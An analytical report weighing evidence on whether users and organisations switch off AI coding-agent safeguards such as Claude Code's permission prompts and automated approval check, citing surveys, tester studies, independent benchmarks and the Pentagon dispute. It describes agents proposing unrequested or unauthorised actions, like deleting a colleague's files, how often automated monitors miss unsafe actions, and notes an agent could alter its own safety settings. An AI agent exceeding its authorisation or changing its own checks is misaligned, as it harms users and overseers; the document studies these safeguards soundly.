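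The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence that the prompts are unnecessary. Like the override rates in hospitals, it does not measure how many decisions were mistakes. Some of the approved commands were presumably dangerous, and users may have refused some harmless ones because they wanted the work done differently.

Anthropic contrasts this figure with users' 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. This suggests that people do think when a question is worth thinking about. But users can reject a safe plan as a matter of taste, so the contrast does not prove that people are careless with prompts.

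Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short, familiar command can run a script that contains almost anything, so even a conscientious user may be unable to judge it from the prompt. As with accident reports, these numbers do not measure how often the same habits cause no trouble.

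### How often people switch the prompts off

Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some time bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed almost anything.

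Trębacz and colleagues found similar behavior at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal users had approved every command beginning with the word "python", which lets an agent run any program written in that language. These users work at an AI company, so they are unlikely to have done this out of ignorance of the technology.

The 25% figure comes from counting real sessions, so it is better evidence than the German estimates for machines. It still doesn't measure how much danger people accepted, because some of those sessions probably used isolation as a compensating measure. Anthropic's documentation recommends bypassing prompts only in an isolated environment, where an agent can't damage the user's own computer.

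The third premise, that the settings are easy to change, is true of Claude Code unless an administrator has restricted them. A user enables the bypass when starting the program and has to accept a warning only the first time. Bypassing an interlock on a factory machine takes more effort, because the worker has to find a spare part or a piece of tape.

### What people catch when the prompts are on

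Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do programming tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being assessed but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. No dangerous command could run, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user.

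The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

A person and the check working together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. At their overall detection rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to spot too. A second reviewer adds little when they miss the same things as the first, as happened with the second key at the Delaware City plant.

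Testers also did worse later in long sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw just one planted command, so these figures compare different people and don't show whether any individual got worse. The difference is still what one would expect if people stop reading prompts after approving dozens of harmless ones.

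The study has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a commercial decision. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being assessed could have made them more careful. Anthropic reports the dangerous commands that the check blocked, but not how many harmless ones it stopped in the same sessions.

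People performed much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of e-mails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these excessive actions and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required.

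The tasks were very different, so the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% could have several causes. Yan used only 18 prompts, and each described an action in plain language, such as reading the user's private messages. Participants also judged each action separately, with 88% letting the assistant call the airport unasked to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People can evidently use permission prompts well when there are few of them and the consequences are clear.

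Yan also tested whether people do better by deciding in advance. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer, and then they usually said yes. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. But if people leave most decisions until the last moment, rules they set calmly will not protect them much when they are in a hurry.

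### Careful people and risky work

Checking an AI agent's finished work and checking its steps along the way seem to be separate habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI programming agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was still 61%.

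For six of the seven types of action, the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were also less careful (70% against 43%). This second difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

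These volunteers described their own habits and may not represent developers in general. Their answers suggest that people don't automatically take care over approvals when the work is important, but they don't show that dangerous work makes people careless.

### Replacing the prompt with an automated check

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, its automated check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans, and later on all of them. This is closer to redesigning a press guard that gets in the way than to taping it open. If the check interrupts people less, they have less reason to bypass it.

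The check can achieve this even if most of its blocks are mistaken. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which an agent had gone too far. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the check would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be right. An alarm with that record would annoy a person, but here the agent receives the block and usually tries another way, so the user may never notice. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

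How well such checks perform depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, carried out in April with deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because edits to files inside a project never reached the check. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests in November to test the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

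| Test | Who or what decided | Unsafe or unauthorised actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planted commands | Paid testers | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's planted commands | Automated check | 89% |
| Yan's simulated day | People approving every action | 59.6% |
| Anthropic's 52 real cases | Automated check | 83% |
| OpenAI's artificial cases of agents going too far | Automated check | 90.3% |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | Automated check | 19% |
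| Yang and colleagues, original requests | Three automated checks | 7% to 46% |
| Yang and colleagues, permission spelled out | Three automated checks | 74% to 92% |

The developers' own figures are far better than the independent figures for ambiguous requests, but the tests measure different things. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous. In one task from the independent test, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check had no information showing that this was forbidden. In the November test, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

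Adding a sentence that stated the limits made all three checks much more accurate and cut the share of permitted actions they wrongly blocked from between 10 and 42% to 2 or 3%. Using a more powerful model for the check did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 attempts. The added sentences came from the test's answer key, so these results are the best case. A real user would have to think of the right limit and write it down. People in a hurry are probably less likely to do that, so pressure could weaken an automated check even when nobody switches it off.

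Switching off an effective check also does more harm than switching off prompts that users hardly read. Suppose an agent proposes 100 clearly dangerous commands. By Anthropic's figures, about 86 would get past a person reading prompts and 11 would get past the automated check. If a quarter of the commands came in sessions with no safeguard, the number getting through would rise from 86 to 90 with prompts, but would triple from 11 to 33 with the automated check. The best evidence that the new default is an improvement would be a fall in the share of sessions that bypass all review.

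### Do people relax the settings under pressure?

Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described paying less attention when time was short. One, imagining a three-hour deadline, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver. In the survey, 33.6% of the respondents who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. The interviews are direct evidence of schedule pressure, but they come from a handful of people.

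The same study also found the opposite tendency. About 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write or delete files, or to gain extra privileges, more carefully than others, and 70% said they watched an agent more closely when the work was important or risky. A crisis combines high stakes with little time, and the survey evidence does not show which has more effect on how carefully people check. The study of developers of safety-critical systems by Wu and colleagues is a reason not to assume that high stakes have the greater effect.

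The evidence for the fourth premise, which concerns organisations, is mixed. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Claude Code. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated the prompts, but the company thought skipping them was too dangerous to allow. One engineer had begun building his own automated check to approve routine actions and send sensitive ones to a person. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, goes back to checking each step by hand when an agent is working on live systems.

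These companies replaced a tiresome safeguard with another and kept human review for some risky work, which we would not expect from the fourth premise. But Anthropic published the accounts to promote its product, and none of them describes a company in an emergency. In worse precedents from industry, supervisors at Bayer left their accounts logged in for operators to use, and Uber turned off a car's built-in emergency braking before the crash in Tempe.

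For programming agents, the first three premises are well supported and the fourth is plausible. There is good evidence that many users will relax their settings, but much less evidence that they will relax them most when the pressure is highest.

### The Pentagon's refusal of limits on use

Sometimes a customer objects to a limit before anyone can bypass it. Anthropic asked the US government to promise not to use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

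Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

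This dispute over terms differs from an operator's bypass. An operator disables an existing safeguard, usually alone or with a few colleagues, to get a particular job done. The Pentagon objected openly, as an organisation, to conditions on future use. Such conditions may exist only in a contract, with no automatic safeguard to enforce them. The closest parallel among the civilian cases is the American seat-belt interlock, which Congress stopped regulators from requiring after drivers complained.

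The dispute is therefore weak evidence for the fourth premise. It shows that a powerful customer may refuse a developer's limits altogether, even when no deadline or emergency explains the refusal, but not that soldiers would switch off a safety setting in a crisis or that the Pentagon would let them.

The appeals ruling is more relevant to the idea that developers can protect a setting by keeping control of it. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army sees a limit it cannot change as a sign that an outside company could interfere with its equipment, though the same limit may reassure the developer.

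### Where software differs from machinery

The maker of a power press has little control over it once it is in a factory, but an AI developer can fix some limits permanently. For example, Anthropic designed the automated check in its auto mode never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination. The user can still send them by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand. An administrator can forbid the mode that skips prompts, but users can still switch to approving actions themselves.

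Software can also record every change to a setting, whereas a press keeps no record when someone uses a spare part to bypass its gate switch. Someone still has to keep and read the software's logs, however, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted lasting records of agents' activity.

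A setting can expire automatically, as reactor bypasses should. In Claude Code, a user can bypass the prompts for a single session or make the bypass the default, which lasts until someone changes it. In some modes, the prompt that protects important folders from deletion is safe to leave unanswered, like the Deepwater Millennium's general alarm, because Claude Code refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes.

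The same central control can make mistakes larger. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees at once. Suppose each employee has a 2% chance of having a safeguard off on any given day. If they decide separately, about 11 will be unprotected on a typical day. If one administrator with the same 2% chance decides for everyone, all 550 will be protected on about 49 days out of 50 and unprotected on the other day. The average number of unprotected people is the same, but a dangerous fault on that one day could affect the whole company. Central control is still an advantage if the administrator is much more careful than the average user.

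An AI agent may also alter a safety setting itself, which is why Anthropic restricts agents' access to their own permission settings.

### Military crises

None of these civilian cases directly tests what armed forces would do with AI safety settings in a crisis, so any conclusion about that is an inference. The programmers in the surveys had deadlines and the testers had nothing at stake, while a commander may believe that waiting for approval will get people killed.

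That belief would sometimes be correct. The captain of Lufthansa flight 1829 was right to resist a protection that was pushing his aircraft towards the ground, and a military system could similarly block an action that people urgently need. The Formosa and Sterigenics accidents suggest the opposite danger, that people who misunderstand what is happening will override a safeguard that is working properly. Either could happen in war, where an enemy may also be trying to mislead the people making the decision.

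Military organisations might relax safety settings less readily than companies if they train people to follow strict procedures and punish unauthorised changes, but more readily if commanders can authorise the change and expect to be held responsible for delays. The civilian evidence supports taking both possibilities seriously, but it can't be used to estimate how likely either is. Records from military exercises that combined time pressure with false alarms would be more informative than further surveys of programmers.
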